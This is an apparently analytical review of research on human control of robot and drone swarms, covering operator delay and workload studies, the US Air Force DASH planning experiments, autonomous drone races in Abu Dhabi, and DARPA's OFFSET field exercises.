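Walker and colleagues used the same rule, at the same two-second interval, for 40 simulated robots. The time such a swarm takes to settle depends on which robots can sense each other. If every robot can sense all the others, one round of averaging is enough for them to agree. A scattered swarm needs more rounds, and one that has split into separate groups may never agree.

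In the experiment, 21 people searched a square 100 metres wide for 40 hidden targets. A target counted as found only if at least six robots detected it together, so keeping the swarm connected was important. Each person searched once without delay, once with a ten-second delay in each direction between operator and swarm, and once with the same delay and a display that predicted where the robots would be.

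| | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands given | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Connectivity of the swarm (higher is better) | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |
| Targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |

The delay made people wait to see what their last command had done, which helped the swarm hold together. Walker and colleagues count this as considerable support for neglect benevolence. But people found fewer targets with the delay, because they were also seeing outdated information. When the predictive display removed most of that handicap, people still gave few commands and found about as many targets as they did without a delay, but not more. The experiment therefore does not show that waiting improved the result of the mission.

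The best moment to act also depended on what the operator wanted. Participants could switch on a rule that kept neighbouring robots between 1.5 and 3 metres apart. Those who used it often covered more ground, but their swarms followed the ordered heading less accurately, because the robots were adjusting their spacing while still converging on a common heading. Participants who used the rule less often found a similar number of targets.

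People seem to learn with experience to wait before intervening in a swarm. Kapellmann-Zafra, Salomons and colleagues (2016), in *Human-Robot Swarm Interaction with Limited Situational Awareness*, had people help 25 simulated robots gather into one cluster in an arena divided by two walls. Three experts from the development team waited 43 seconds on average before acting, while untrained participants with the same limited view waited three to six seconds. The experts gathered 76% to 99% of the robots, depending on the trial, and the untrained participants 45% to 59%. The difference can't all be due to waiting, since the experts also spent more of their time checking the robots' sensors and less of it moving the robots. Waiting alone would not have been enough, because the robots' rule for gathering could not get them around the walls. With no commands at all, only 42% of them ended up in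 the largest cluster.

Experiments reviewed in *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (2020) found that swarms needed an operator's help in areas with many obstacles and narrow passages, but that performance fell when operators intervened so much throughout a mission that they prevented the automation from working.

### Sharing the decision

A swarm can fail both when its operator leaves it alone and when the operator steers it constantly. *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems* (Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall, 2019) tests how much influence an operator should have, using 100 simulated robots modelled on honeybees looking for a nest. The robots explored, returned to a central hub and recruited others to the sites they found, until enough of them agreed on one. A military swarm might use a similar process to choose a landing site or an observation post.

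By itself, the swarm chose the best site in 34% of 300 simulations. Thirty-six people then tried to help by placing beacons that attracted the robots. With their help, the swarm chose the best site in 60% of 108 trials. The gain depended on how much influence people had and on how good their map was:

| Influence | Accurate map | Best site missing from map | Sites mislabelled | All maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
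| Up to eight beacons at once | 50% | 67% | 92% | 69% |
| One beacon at a time | 92% | 33% | 58% | 61% |
| One beacon, with software limiting its effect | 75% | 33% | 42% | 50% |

Each of the nine combinations had only 12 trials, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the overall pattern makes sense. People with many beacons could send robots to check a doubtful map. When the map was accurate, the extra beacons gave them more chances to disturb a swarm that was close to a decision, and four of those 12 trials ended without a choice.

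The improvement over the swarm alone should be discounted somewhat, because Ashcraft and colleagues designed the environments to be difficult for the swarm and to include patterns that a person could recognise. Participants also had a map, which the robots did not have. The experiment shows that people can help when they have information or insight that the software lacks, but not that they would improve a typical search.

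Testing with simulated operators is a poor substitute for testing with real ones. Ashcraft and colleagues first tested the software that limited the operator's influence with two simulated operators, and it worked. One, which updated its choice as the robots reported back, succeeded in 63% of trials with the limits and 46% with eight unrestricted beacons. With real people, the same limits gave the worst results. A simulated operator that never questioned its map failed in all 60 trials with eight beacons and a faulty map, while people in that position succeeded in 19 of 24.

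Persistent human guidance could nevertheless cause heavy losses. In another set of simulations, traps unknown to the operator surrounded the best site. The swarm lost at least 80% of its robots when strong beacons kept directing them towards the site, but no more than 21% when weaker beacons affected only robots already exploring nearby.

Revising a machine's decision also takes time, even when the person has something to contribute. Participants in the honeybee study spent most of each trial getting the swarm to settle, and Ashcraft and colleagues think that letting the person make the final choice would have saved much of that time with little effect on accuracy. Operators in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment similarly lost time trying to perfect the software's schedule.

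Software can instead move the drones while a person interprets their camera images. *Demonstrating Performance Benefits of Human-Swarm Teaming* (Hunt, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) presents HARIS, a simulator for experiments of this kind. In its standard search-and-rescue mission, five drones divide 12 possible casualties among themselves and fly to each one to check it. The image gets sharper as a drone approaches, but the operator can decide early whether it shows a casualty, which saves the drone the rest of the journey. The score is the number of classifications per minute multiplied by their accuracy.

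This design compares a swarm working alone with the same swarm helped by a human, but the paper demonstrates the simulator and reports no participants' scores. It says that a human-swarm team should score higher. The simulated swarm also cannot recognise a casualty from a distance, which gives a person who can an obvious advantage. That advantage might disappear if the drones carried ordinary image-recognition software.

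Shared control can also mean that a person and a program both influence where the drones go. In *Measuring Human-Robot Team Benefits Under Time Pressure in a Virtual Reality Testbed*, Popović, Schlafly and colleagues tested this on people who were busy with another task, as a soldier might be. Sixteen participants ran through a virtual city collecting treasure while three pursuers hunted them. Three drones searched overhead, and a small map showed any people they found but did not distinguish pursuers from pedestrians.

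Each participant tried five arrangements. In one, they had no drones. In the others, they drew a route for each drone, shaded areas for the drones to search, left the search to software, or used shared control, which gave equal weight to the shaded areas and the software's priorities. The software concentrated on the participant's blind spots and on people the drones had already found. It had no information about where the treasure was, so only the participant could tell which streets would matter next. The score was one point for each treasure plus three for each life left after five minutes.

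Eight "experts", who had spent at least 1,000 hours playing video games, scored best with shared control, while eight "novices" scored best when the software ran the drones alone. The evidence for this contrast is weak. The differences between arrangements were not quite significant among the experts (p = 0.07), and the only significant difference among the novices was the advantage of full autonomy over drawing routes. Popović and colleagues also report a significant difference in how the arrangements affected the two groups (p = 0.017), but their test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.066. They analysed only eight of the 24 experienced players who took part, picked at random to match the number of novices. Analysing all 24 would have given a better estimate.

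The evidence that shared control reduces effort is more convincing. Participants gave significantly fewer commands with shared control than when they shaded areas without the software's help or drew routes. Nearly all preferred shading areas to the other ways of giving commands, and only one preferred to give no commands. Novices scored best when they gave no commands, so people's preferences are not a reliable guide to which arrangement works best.

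Simplifying the commands can help even when the operator cannot communicate with the swarm. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper*, Yadav, Jörg and Jain (2026) had people herd 25 simulated animals into a pen by controlling a robot sheepdog. In some trials, people steered it with a joystick. In others, they pressed buttons to make it circle left or right, drive the flock forward or stop, and software worked out its path from the shape of the flock. People performed better and reported less workload with the buttons. Improving direct steering had a more limited benefit in *Body-Motion Control of a Simulated Aerial Swarm from a First-Person View* (2026). Its 14 participants finished a task 19.4% faster by moving their bodies than with a standard transmitter, but with more physical effort and no detectable change in accuracy or total workload.

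### What loads the operator

The workload an operator reports can depend on recent changes in the swarm's size as well as on the number of drones. Hunt and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 drones flying across a map. One drone vanished during each clip, and the viewer had to report its colour and rate their own workload. When the swarm shrank by two drones from one clip to the next, people tended to report a higher workload than if it had been the smaller size all along. When it grew by two, they reported the same workload or a lower one. This effect disappeared when the swarm changed by eight or more drones, perhaps because a large change made people start afresh. Large increases also reduced accuracy, while small changes in either direction hardly affected it.

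A swarm under fire usually loses drones a few at a time. If the result carries over to combat, its operator would not feel the full relief of having fewer drones to watch. But the differences were modest, and the task was artificial. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that software could often report a lost drone automatically and that real operators would spend more time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems.

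Professional pilots also reach a limit when they watch drones individually. In *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), six pilots used headsets to view a three-dimensional model of a building site, where they could follow up to 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings. The drones flew by themselves unless the pilot took over. Pilots kept a good understanding of the situation with five to ten drones. With more, they stopped following the whole fleet and reacted to alerts. Six people are too few to set a precise limit, and an operator could handle more drones if they took orders as a group. The change in behaviour still matters, because an operator who only reacts to alerts depends on the software to detect problems.

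Situation awareness is an operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025) measured it in 31 people who guided 20 simulated robots towards a target and marked dangerous areas for the robots to avoid. The researchers paused the task twice, hid the screen and asked questions such as where the robots were and how many might soon enter danger. People who answered better tended to finish with their robots closer to the target, with a correlation of −0.61 between awareness and remaining distance. Knowing the robots' current positions and predicting the next few seconds mattered most.

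Capable people may do well on both measures, so a correlation does not show that awareness caused the better performance. Wattearachchi and colleagues also focused on the second attempt at each task partly because it had more significant correlations, which makes the relationship look more dependable than it may be. Practice did not always help. With dangers scattered around the map, the typical distance from the target fell from 7.8 to 2.5 metres on the second attempt, but with moving dangers it rose from 2.4 to 9.5 metres.

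People's ratings of their own awareness were less useful, because they did not correlate significantly with performance. According to the paper, people who knew more also rated their awareness higher, but the correlation it reports is −0.51, which would mean the opposite. Until someone resolves that contradiction, an operator's confidence is a poor basis for judging whether they understand what the swarm is doing.

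In the experiment by Kapellmann-Zafra and colleagues, untrained participants who could see the whole arena from above gathered 90% of the robots, matching the swarm's own performance in an arena without walls. Participants without the overhead view had only the sensors of one robot at a time, and they did no better than a program that issued random commands in the same proportions. The controls were the same in both cases, so the missing overhead view explains most of the difference. An operator whose drones can send back little information may therefore contribute little, even with good judgement.

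Better images help operators but take time to get. Abioye, Naiseh and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Data Visualisation Quality and Task Density on Human-Swarm Interaction*, used HARIS to test 120 people recruited online. Participants decided whether blurred aerial images showed a casualty or something else, such as an animal or a tree. Half could also request a sharper image, which meant waiting for a spare drone to fly out and back.

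| | Blurred images only | Sharper images on request |
|---|---|---|
| Images classified | 720 | 656 |
| Correct | 73% | 87% |
| Real casualties dismissed | 83 | 49 |

People who could request sharper images also reported a higher workload and took longer. They requested a sharper image in 47% of cases, and were right in 88% of those cases and in 86% of the cases they decided from the blurred image alone. A likely reason for the small gap is that they judged the clear cases at once and requested sharper images for the doubtful ones. If so, much of the benefit came from being able to postpone a difficult decision, which people with only blurred images could not do.

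Abioye and colleagues conclude that the two groups performed similarly overall, but their score gives twice as much weight to speed as to accuracy. A commander choosing what to attack would probably want different weights, and with more emphasis on accuracy the group with sharper images would come out ahead. The number of images in a mission, eight or twelve, had no significant effect on people's workload or trust, although that range is small compared with what 100 drones could send.

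### How far the results carry over

Most of these participants were students or people recruited online, with training that lasted from a few minutes to about an hour. Their results are a poor guide to what a professional swarm operator could do after months of practice. In an experiment by Kapellmann-Zafra and colleagues, three people with an hour of training gathered 57% to 69% of the robots, between the results of the untrained participants and those of the experts. Laboratory experiments may therefore exaggerate the advantage of software over people.

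These experiments may also overstate how well people perform, because nobody was in danger. Participants lost points for mistakes, and the mission ended after a few minutes. A military operator could be tired or under attack, and might have to keep watching for hours while very little happened. Popović and colleagues added time pressure and pursuers, but losing a life in a game is only mildly stressful. None of the missions included an enemy who studied the swarm's habits and tried to deceive it, which would be a problem for both people and programs.

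The software was simple too, even for its time. Several of the results in which people did well depend on a weakness in a particular program, so better programs could overturn them. In Kolling and colleagues' experiment, for example, the potential fields beat the participants on the same maps where the random-motion programs had struggled. The honeybee swarm also had a weakness that better software might fix. Its robots returned to the hub as soon as they found any site, so poor sites near the hub could keep them from finding better ones behind. In one simulated environment, such sites reduced the swarm's success from 95% to 55%. A rule that sent some robots past the nearest sites might solve the problem without a person.

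Image recognition is another likely candidate for automation. The drones in Abioye and colleagues' study did no image processing, so people had to interpret the images. The study measured how much a sharper image helps a person, but did not test whether a person or a modern recognition program would make fewer mistakes with the same image.

Newer software could also change what operators have to do. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) describes a system in which the operator types one sentence, such as a request to check houses that might be on fire. The software plans a mission for up to five drones and returns the locations of any incidents with supporting camera images. It would make box-drawing and beacons unnecessary for such a task. Its developers tested it without human participants, so they don't yet know whether operators would notice if the software misunderstood the sentence or missed a house.

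Neglect benevolence might become less important as well. It arises when drones need time to agree by exchanging information with their neighbours. A central planner can send every drone a new heading directly, and even a decentralised swarm could delay a badly timed command until the swarm has settled. The related problem of delay may need little software to address. Walker and colleagues' predictive display only extended each robot's current course in a straight line, yet it recovered about two-thirds of the targets that people had lost because of the delay.

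Better software may not remove the need for good information. Untrained people were excellent at gathering robots when they could see the arena, but did no better than chance when they could not. The honeybee experiment also suggests that people are most useful when the information is wrong and they can check it. Automating the search would take away some of the operator's work, and possibly some of their chances to discover the error.

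## Contests between software and trained pilots or planners

Two series of contests since 2025 have pitted software against professionals, which most of the laboratory experiments did not do. In the US Air Force's DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), software and military staff planned air operations. In Abu Dhabi, autonomous drones raced champion pilots. Neither series involved a military swarm, but planning an air operation resembles dividing up a swarm's tasks, and racing tests the fast flying that each drone in a swarm must do for itself.

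### The DASH rounds

The military participants in DASH were mainly air battle managers, who follow a battle on screens and direct aircraft. At events in Las Vegas that typically lasted two weeks, software companies and a team of Air Force programmers built tools for one step of the planning process, with advice from the battle managers. The Air Force then tested the tools in simulated battles.

In the first round, in April 2025, battle managers from the United States and Canada had to work out which actions towards an object on the screen were possible, permitted and desirable, whether attacking, rescuing or resupplying it. They worked through one scenario unaided and then similar ones with tools from five teams. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an Air Force press release, reports that their average decision time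 with the tools fell to a seventh of their unaided time. The software also produced three times as many valid solutions as people alone, with a similar error rate. Since everyone worked unaided first, practice may explain part of the gain.

In the second round, in July 2025, crews had to choose the best available weapon for a known target. Seven teams built tools, and human-only crews competed against crews with software, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The third round followed in September, again with seven teams, and British battle managers joined the Americans and Canadians. Participants had to produce "courses of action", which are plans that set out routes, timing, fuel and supporting forces. A larger experiment in May 2026, called MASH, linked tools for all three steps.

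| Round | Task | People unaided | Software, or people using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Identifying possible actions | Baseline | Decisions seven times as fast; three times as many valid solutions; similar error rate |
| DASH 2 | Choosing weapons | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds; similar error rate; one tool about 70% valid |
| DASH 3 | Producing whole plans | About 19 minutes; 48% workable | Under a minute; 97% workable for the best tool |
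| MASH | All three steps | One task in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six tasks in the same time |

The MASH figures are weaker evidence than the others. They come from one captain's description of his team's work. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* quotes him but does not give the share of plans that were workable. The captain was also comparing his team with itself a week earlier, before it had practised. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force group behind the experiments, said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that the data was still being analysed.

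### Faster plans, and more of them

Software was much faster than people in every round, but the Air Force's figures for the size of the advantage conflict. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that software was about 400 times as fast per plan, using second-round times from Major General Robert Claude, a member of Ohlund's group. The wait for a complete set of plans, which matters more to a commander, fell by a factor of 120. However, Ohlund put the gain at 16-fold in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. An airman who took part said the unaided process took about 10 minutes, not 16. The safest conclusion is that software reduced ten minutes or more of work to seconds.

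A saving of that size would matter when controlling a swarm. If a missile launcher stays in one place for ten minutes, a new plan that takes 16 minutes to produce comes too late. But a commander who checks the software's plan before using it loses some of the time saved.

A large number of plans can make checking harder. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At ten seconds each, a person would need nearly 17 hours to read 6,000 solutions. The tools ranked their suggestions by how well they fitted the commander's intentions so that a battle manager could look at only the first few. This makes the ranking as important as the plans, because a battle manager is unlikely to see a good option ranked 200th.

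In Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Ohlund sees a different use for the extra plans: the commander can switch to another existing plan if the situation changes. His example is a bomber that can approach its target from several directions, each with its own risks and need for support. A swarm could also use spare plans after losing drones or radio contact, provided that the plans differ enough that the same event wouldn't ruin them all.

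Software can also suggest options that people would overlook. One sergeant told DefenseScoop that he would automatically have sent a reconnaissance aircraft to investigate something on the ground, although a satellite might have done the job without risking a crew. An option he had not considered was probably more useful to him than hundreds of variations on a familiar one.

### Were the plans any good?

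After the second round, Claude warned that some of the software's plans would not work. The errors were subtle. In one case, the software proposed an infrared-guided weapon although clouds would have blocked the weapon's view of the target. Another officer said the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message. Yet only days earlier, the Air Force had announced that the software was about as accurate as people (Henley, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*).

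Both statements can be true, because Claude described faults in the software's plans but did not give the share of human plans that had faults. People may have made just as many mistakes. According to the release, changing one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%, but this is an estimate for a single tool, not a measured result.

In the third round, 97% of the best tool's plans were workable, compared with 48% of people's. Several changes since the second round make it hard to tell how much the software itself improved. The task was different, so the scores are not directly comparable, and many of the companies had returned with more experience. Data preparation also helped. Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) that the company behind the best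 tool had converted all the briefing material, including every spreadsheet and written instruction, into a form its software could use.

People and software received the same briefing, about 20 pages that included the commander's intentions and the chance that each weapon would defeat a given target. Under pressure, people forgot or misremembered some of it, while the best tools used all of it. This advantage would probably carry over to a swarm, where a planner has to track every drone's battery, sensors and weapons, but it depends on someone having prepared the data correctly.

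The third round was a poor test of whether the software had overcome the weakness Claude described, because the simulation did not fully include weather. Staff announced weather effects by hand, for instance by declaring an airfield closed. A tool could therefore score well without having learned to avoid infrared weapons on a cloudy day.

The score of 48% also understates what specialists can do. Ohlund said that the Air Force had deliberately taken the participants "outside of their comfort zone" by giving them an hour to solve problems that involved ships, satellites and electronic warfare as well as aircraft. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The participants also had to use unclassified substitutes for their normal data. Such operations were new to the software too, but unfamiliar data and time pressure did not cause it to lose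 information.

Choosing the best tool after the event makes the gap look wider, because the human score covers the participants in general. A fairer comparison would match the best tool with the best human crew, or the average tool with the average crew. The Air Force, which hopes to buy such software, also ran the experiment and scored the plans. Henley does not report how the judges defined a workable plan or whether they knew which plans came from software. Still, a gap of 49 percentage points is too large to dismiss. Software probably had an advantage on these unfamiliar problems, but it might be much smaller against specialists.

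Even a score of 97% could lead to many flawed plans, because producing a course of action is only one of 13 steps toward an executable plan. If software carried out all 13 steps and got each one right 97% of the time, independently of the others, only about 67% of plans would be free of errors. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

### Checking the software's plans

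None of the published DASH results compares people alone, software alone and the two together on the same problems. The first round mostly measured how much software helped people, while the main result of the third compared software's plans with people's. It is therefore unclear whether people improve the software's plans by editing them. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in the third round, called some of the output "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation, which suggests that people still had useful work to do.

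Operators may not always know enough to check the software's plans. The sergeant who learned about satellites said that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' equipment. Someone without that training might approve a plan that misuses a satellite because it doesn't look wrong to them. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Major General Luke Cropsey, who is responsible for the Air Force's command systems, recommends giving software narrow tasks so that operators have a good idea of what the answer should look like. This advice suits a swarm's search plan, which an operator can inspect on a map. It is harder to follow when several tools work in sequence, as in MASH, because a mistake by the first can lead to a plausible but wrong answer from the last.

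Language models could take over more of this planning. UAV-SwarmAgent already does this for a few drones, but its tests did not compare it with human planners. The US Army is developing a tool that would let commanders explore courses of action during live operations. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes early experiments that found benefits and practical constraints, and proposes a way to train software for the task. Ohlund warned that language models may misunderstand military jargon and acronyms, though his team saw no invented facts in the third round. A swarm planner would also need to update its plan as drones crashed or lost contact, which is harder than producing one good plan from a prepared briefing.

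Much of that updating does not require a language model, because assignment methods can already match drones to sites. DASH is more informative about the earlier stage, when someone has to turn orders, weapon data and restrictions into the numbers those methods use.

### The 2025 drone race

In the 2020 AlphaDogfight Trials, sponsored by the US military research agency DARPA, a program from the company Heron Systems beat an experienced Air Force pilot 5–0 in simulated combat (*On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence*, 2021). Stassis (2026), in *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s*, reports that the Air Force recently began testing real F-16s that AI agents can fly.

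In April 2025, a small autonomous drone from Delft University of Technology beat three former world champions in a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi. The pilots flew by first-person view, watching video from a camera on their drone. According to MAVLab's *Autonomous Drone from TU Delft Defeats Human Champions in Historic Racing First*, a statement from the winning team, the organisers designed the drone for both the AI teams and the human pilots. This makes the contest a fairer comparison than one between different aircraft.

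The race was two laps indoors through 11 square gates with openings 1.5 metres wide. The track was 170 metres long, according to *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025). At one point, the drones had to fly through an upper gate and then dive back through the one below it. The autonomous drones had a single forward-facing camera and an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation. They carried their own computers and received no outside information about their position.

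*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Delft drone worked. One neural network found the gates in each camera image. Other software compared them with a map of the course and combined the result with inertial readings to estimate the drone's position and speed. A second, very small network used that estimate to set the power of each motor 500 times a second. At its top speed of 28.23 metres per second (about 100 kilometres per hour), the drone moved less than 6 centimetres between commands.

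The size of the drone's lead over the pilots is uncertain because none of its three opponents has a recorded time in the heat against it. The drone finished its quarter-final in 17.18 seconds and its semi-final in 16.59 seconds, but has no recorded time in the final. The fastest time any of the three pilots recorded in another heat was 19.71 seconds, about three seconds slower than the drone's semi-final. This is only a rough comparison, since a pilot whose opponent has dropped out has no reason to hurry.

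Faster flying was less reliable. Bahnam and colleagues trained several versions of the motor-control network. The most reliable completed 88.4% of 43 flights, with a fastest time of about 23 seconds. A faster version, which won the time trial for autonomous drones, completed five of seven. It crashed twice because violent manoeuvres exceeded the range of the inertial sensor, which made the drone's estimate of its own movement wrong. After the team added a correction, the drone completed the remaining three flights. Faulty camera cables caused two other crashes, although the drone could finish the course with half of its images corrupted.

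A swarm of 100 drones as reliable as the slowest version would lose about 12 on every flight. A military swarm would not normally fly through gates at racing speeds, so it should lose fewer drones this way, but it would also face wind, dust and enemy fire. Simulation may not predict such losses. Bahnam and colleagues found that their simulator predicted flight times well but crashes poorly, because it did not accurately reproduce the vision system's errors.

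### A known course and an uncertain scene

Winning a race requires much less judgement than choosing a target. The racing drone already had a map of the gates and mainly had to work out its position on it. MRS's *Autonomous Racing League 2025 (A2RL)*, from another competing team, confirms that teams received track maps and training data in advance. The gates were identical and did not move. The Delft drone's vision relied heavily on their rectangular shape, whereas Bahnam and colleagues say that people can adapt to differently shaped gates without training.

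The drone's software also learned from clear feedback. In simulation, it gained points for progress and lost them for crashing, and it could repeat the course as often as its developers liked. A program that has to decide whether a vehicle is a missile launcher can't get the answer from a map. The enemy may have disguised the vehicle or put a decoy in its place, and after an attack it may be impossible to find out what the target was. The program can learn from training images what launchers look like, but not whether an attack on one is justified.

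The race is therefore strong evidence about only a few of a swarm's decisions. Software can fly a small drone at least as fast as the best pilots, even with limited sensors. This skill would help a drone avoid an obstacle or follow a moving vehicle in the last seconds of an attack, but not recognise whether the vehicle was an ambulance.

### When something goes wrong

A human pilot won the next Abu Dhabi final, in January 2026. MinChan Kim, a world champion from South Korea, raced an autonomous drone from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute over nine heats. They had won four each when the drone hit a gate in the last heat and could not recover. The institute's team had set the fastest autonomous lap of the championship, 12.032 seconds, according to *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight*, the organisers' release on Business Wire.

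Kim won by being consistent. In the early heats he often let the drone take the lead, flew cleanly and waited for it to crash. Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher at the institute, said that Kim, unlike the drone, could recover from a fall. She also said that unfamiliar lighting could confuse the drone's camera, and that the disturbance from a nearby drone could upset its sensors and make it lose control. The institute published her comments in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026), and it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the weaknesses of its own drone.

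Bunker and Bunker (2026), in *AI Racing Drone Beats Human Controlled FPV Racing Drones on Aerial Racetrack*, call the 2025 result an overlooked "AlphaGo moment" for warfare, after the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. The comparison looks premature because they published it a few weeks after Kim's victory. But Kim won by a single heat against a different team's drone, so his victory does not show that people are generally better racers. The best autonomous drones and the best pilots seem closely matched, with the drones faster on a clear track and the pilots better at recovering from mistakes.

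Autonomous drones have had trouble racing alongside one another, a weakness that matters more for swarms. The Delft drone of 2025 could not detect other drones. In a race with four drones, it flew into another team's drone while trying to overtake and finished third. In a four-drone race in 2026, two drones hit gates almost immediately and a third spun off course, so only one completed the track cleanly. *On Your Own* (2025), a study of autonomous racing, lists coordinating several racers as an open research problem.

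Avoiding collisions is easier for a military swarm than these crashes suggest. The racing drones came from rival teams, flew close together at high speed and had no reason to share their planned paths. Drones in a swarm can exchange positions and keep further apart. If jamming stopped those exchanges, though, each drone would have to detect its neighbours with its own sensors, as the racing drones did.

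The crashes also left little room for argument about who had won, because the clock and the gates decided the result. Unexpected events are harder to score in planning. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that scenarios in the latest DASH experiment included changes to the rules of engagement during the battle, but it gives no performance figures. Ohlund wants future rounds to present ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Judges would then have to decide how much risk to a crew or to civilians a successful attack justified, and experienced officers might reasonably disagree about whether to approve the same plan.

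## The DARPA field exercises with one commander and over 100 robots

In OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a DARPA programme that started in 2017, one person directed a large swarm of real robots through a mock town. By contrast, the DASH crews planned for simulated aircraft, and the racing drones never had to work as a group. At the last OFFSET exercise, held at the US Army's Fort Campbell in November 2021, researchers also measured the commander's workload.

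DARPA wanted a small infantry unit to be able to use up to 250 air and ground robots in a city. *OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET)*, by the programme's manager (Chung, 2021), describes swarms that would grow from 50 robots on two city blocks to 250 on eight, with missions of up to six hours. Two teams built complete systems. Northrop Grumman led one, and Raytheon BBN led the other, CCAST (Command and Control of Aggregate Swarm Tactics), which included Oregon State University and the software company SIFT. The workload measurements come from CCAST. According to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023), the CCAST team hoped to bring at least 250 vehicles but arrived with 139 small drones and 44 wheeled robots, 183 in total, none of which cost more than about $3,900.

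### A town full of printed tags

In the scenario, a hostile force had seized a town, and the swarm had to find and secure a "high-value target" there. The training site had 43 buildings on about ten hectares. DARPA's staff put AprilTags, square printed patterns similar to QR codes, on walls, roofs and boxes. A tag could stand for a civilian, an enemy fighter, a bomb, a way into a building or a piece of intelligence. When a robot's camera read a tag, software looked up its meaning in a table.

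Tags representing enemies or bombs could also send a Bluetooth signal that "neutralised" a robot that came too close. Neutralised drones flew back to the launch area, and neutralised ground robots drove to a medic if the swarm had found one. Robots could disable enemies and bombs by Bluetooth too, although some tags required several robots to act at once.

### Choosing a play

Before each shift, the CCAST team prepared a mission plan and could rehearse it in a simulator. The plan consisted of tactics, which are ready-made behaviours such as inspecting a building, following an object or surrounding an area. During the mission, the commander wore a virtual-reality headset showing a three-dimensional model of the town. The commander released parts of the plan when the time seemed right and added new tactics as the robots found things.

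For a new tactic, the commander usually chose only what to do and where. CCAST's central program, the dispatcher, then picked the nearest free vehicles with the right equipment. To inspect a building, it assigned four drones with forward-facing cameras to the walls and a fifth with a downward-facing camera to the roof. Each drone climbed to a random height between 25 and 50 metres, planned its own route, and flew back by itself when it had finished or its battery ran low. In a university release, Julie Adams of Oregon State University, who led the workload study, compares the commander to a quarterback who picks a play and makes small adjustments to it.

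The Northrop Grumman team divided the decisions in a similar way. *Command and Control of a Large Scale Swarm Using Natural Human Interfaces* (Williamson, Taranta and colleagues, 2023) describes an operator who ordered a tactic by drawing a symbol on a digital map, such as an S over a building to scan it. A server broke the tactic into simple commands, and the robots bid for them. The team normally used two operators, one in a tower and one on the ground with an augmented-reality headset.

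### Brief but frequent overload

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, recorded 12 shifts divided between two commanders. The commander on duty wore a chest strap that measured heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded speech. A meter on the table measured noise. Every five seconds, software used the latest readings to estimate the commander's mental, physical, speech and hearing workload. It added a value for visual workload and combined all five into a score from 0 to 100. A score of 60 or more counted as overload. About every ten minutes, an experimenter also asked the commander to rate each kind of workload, as well as stress and fatigue, from 1 to 7.

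The average score was 46.6, and 377 of the 12,181 usable estimates (3.1%) showed overload. Adams and colleagues give 3.2%, apparently because they divided by the number of normal estimates instead of the total. Yet they write in their abstract that the commander's workload crossed the overload threshold "frequently".

Both statements are correct, because the overloads were common but short. They occurred in eight of the 12 shifts and, at five seconds per estimate, added up to about 31 minutes in 17 hours. In Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, Adams says they lasted "just for a few minutes at a time". The longest lasted four minutes and 15 seconds.

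The start of a mission could also be busier than the overall percentage suggests. On 16 November, the team tried to keep as many vehicles moving as possible for the first 35 minutes, while DARPA's invited guests watched. In that period, 16% of the estimates showed overload, compared with 5% in the rest of the shift. The 16% would be more worrying for a military commander, since an attack could depend on decisions made while most of the swarm was in the air.

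### What caused the peaks

On the day guests attended, the commander launched a large part of the swarm within seconds, and many vehicles blocked one another's routes. The commander would normally have waited for them to clear the blockage on their own but, with guests watching, stepped in early. The highest score of the day, 70.2, came seven minutes into the mission, when the commander was trying to find out which drones were still stuck above the launch area and whether the returning ones had finished their tasks or been tagged by the enemy. The day's longest overload, of more than three and a half minutes, occurred while the commander was working out how many vehicles were active, how many the enemy had neutralised and how many needed new batteries. Better status displays could probably have spared the commander some of this work.

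The longest overload of the exercise came the next day, when very few vehicles were flying. The radio network kept failing, and the team had restarted the system with 30 simulated vehicles. The commander was creating tactics by hand and trying to issue them while the faults continued. About half an hour later, the same commander had more than 100 simulated vehicles at work, and the workload estimates mostly stayed in the normal range. In this shift, the commander's workload depended more on whether the system worked than on the number of vehicles.

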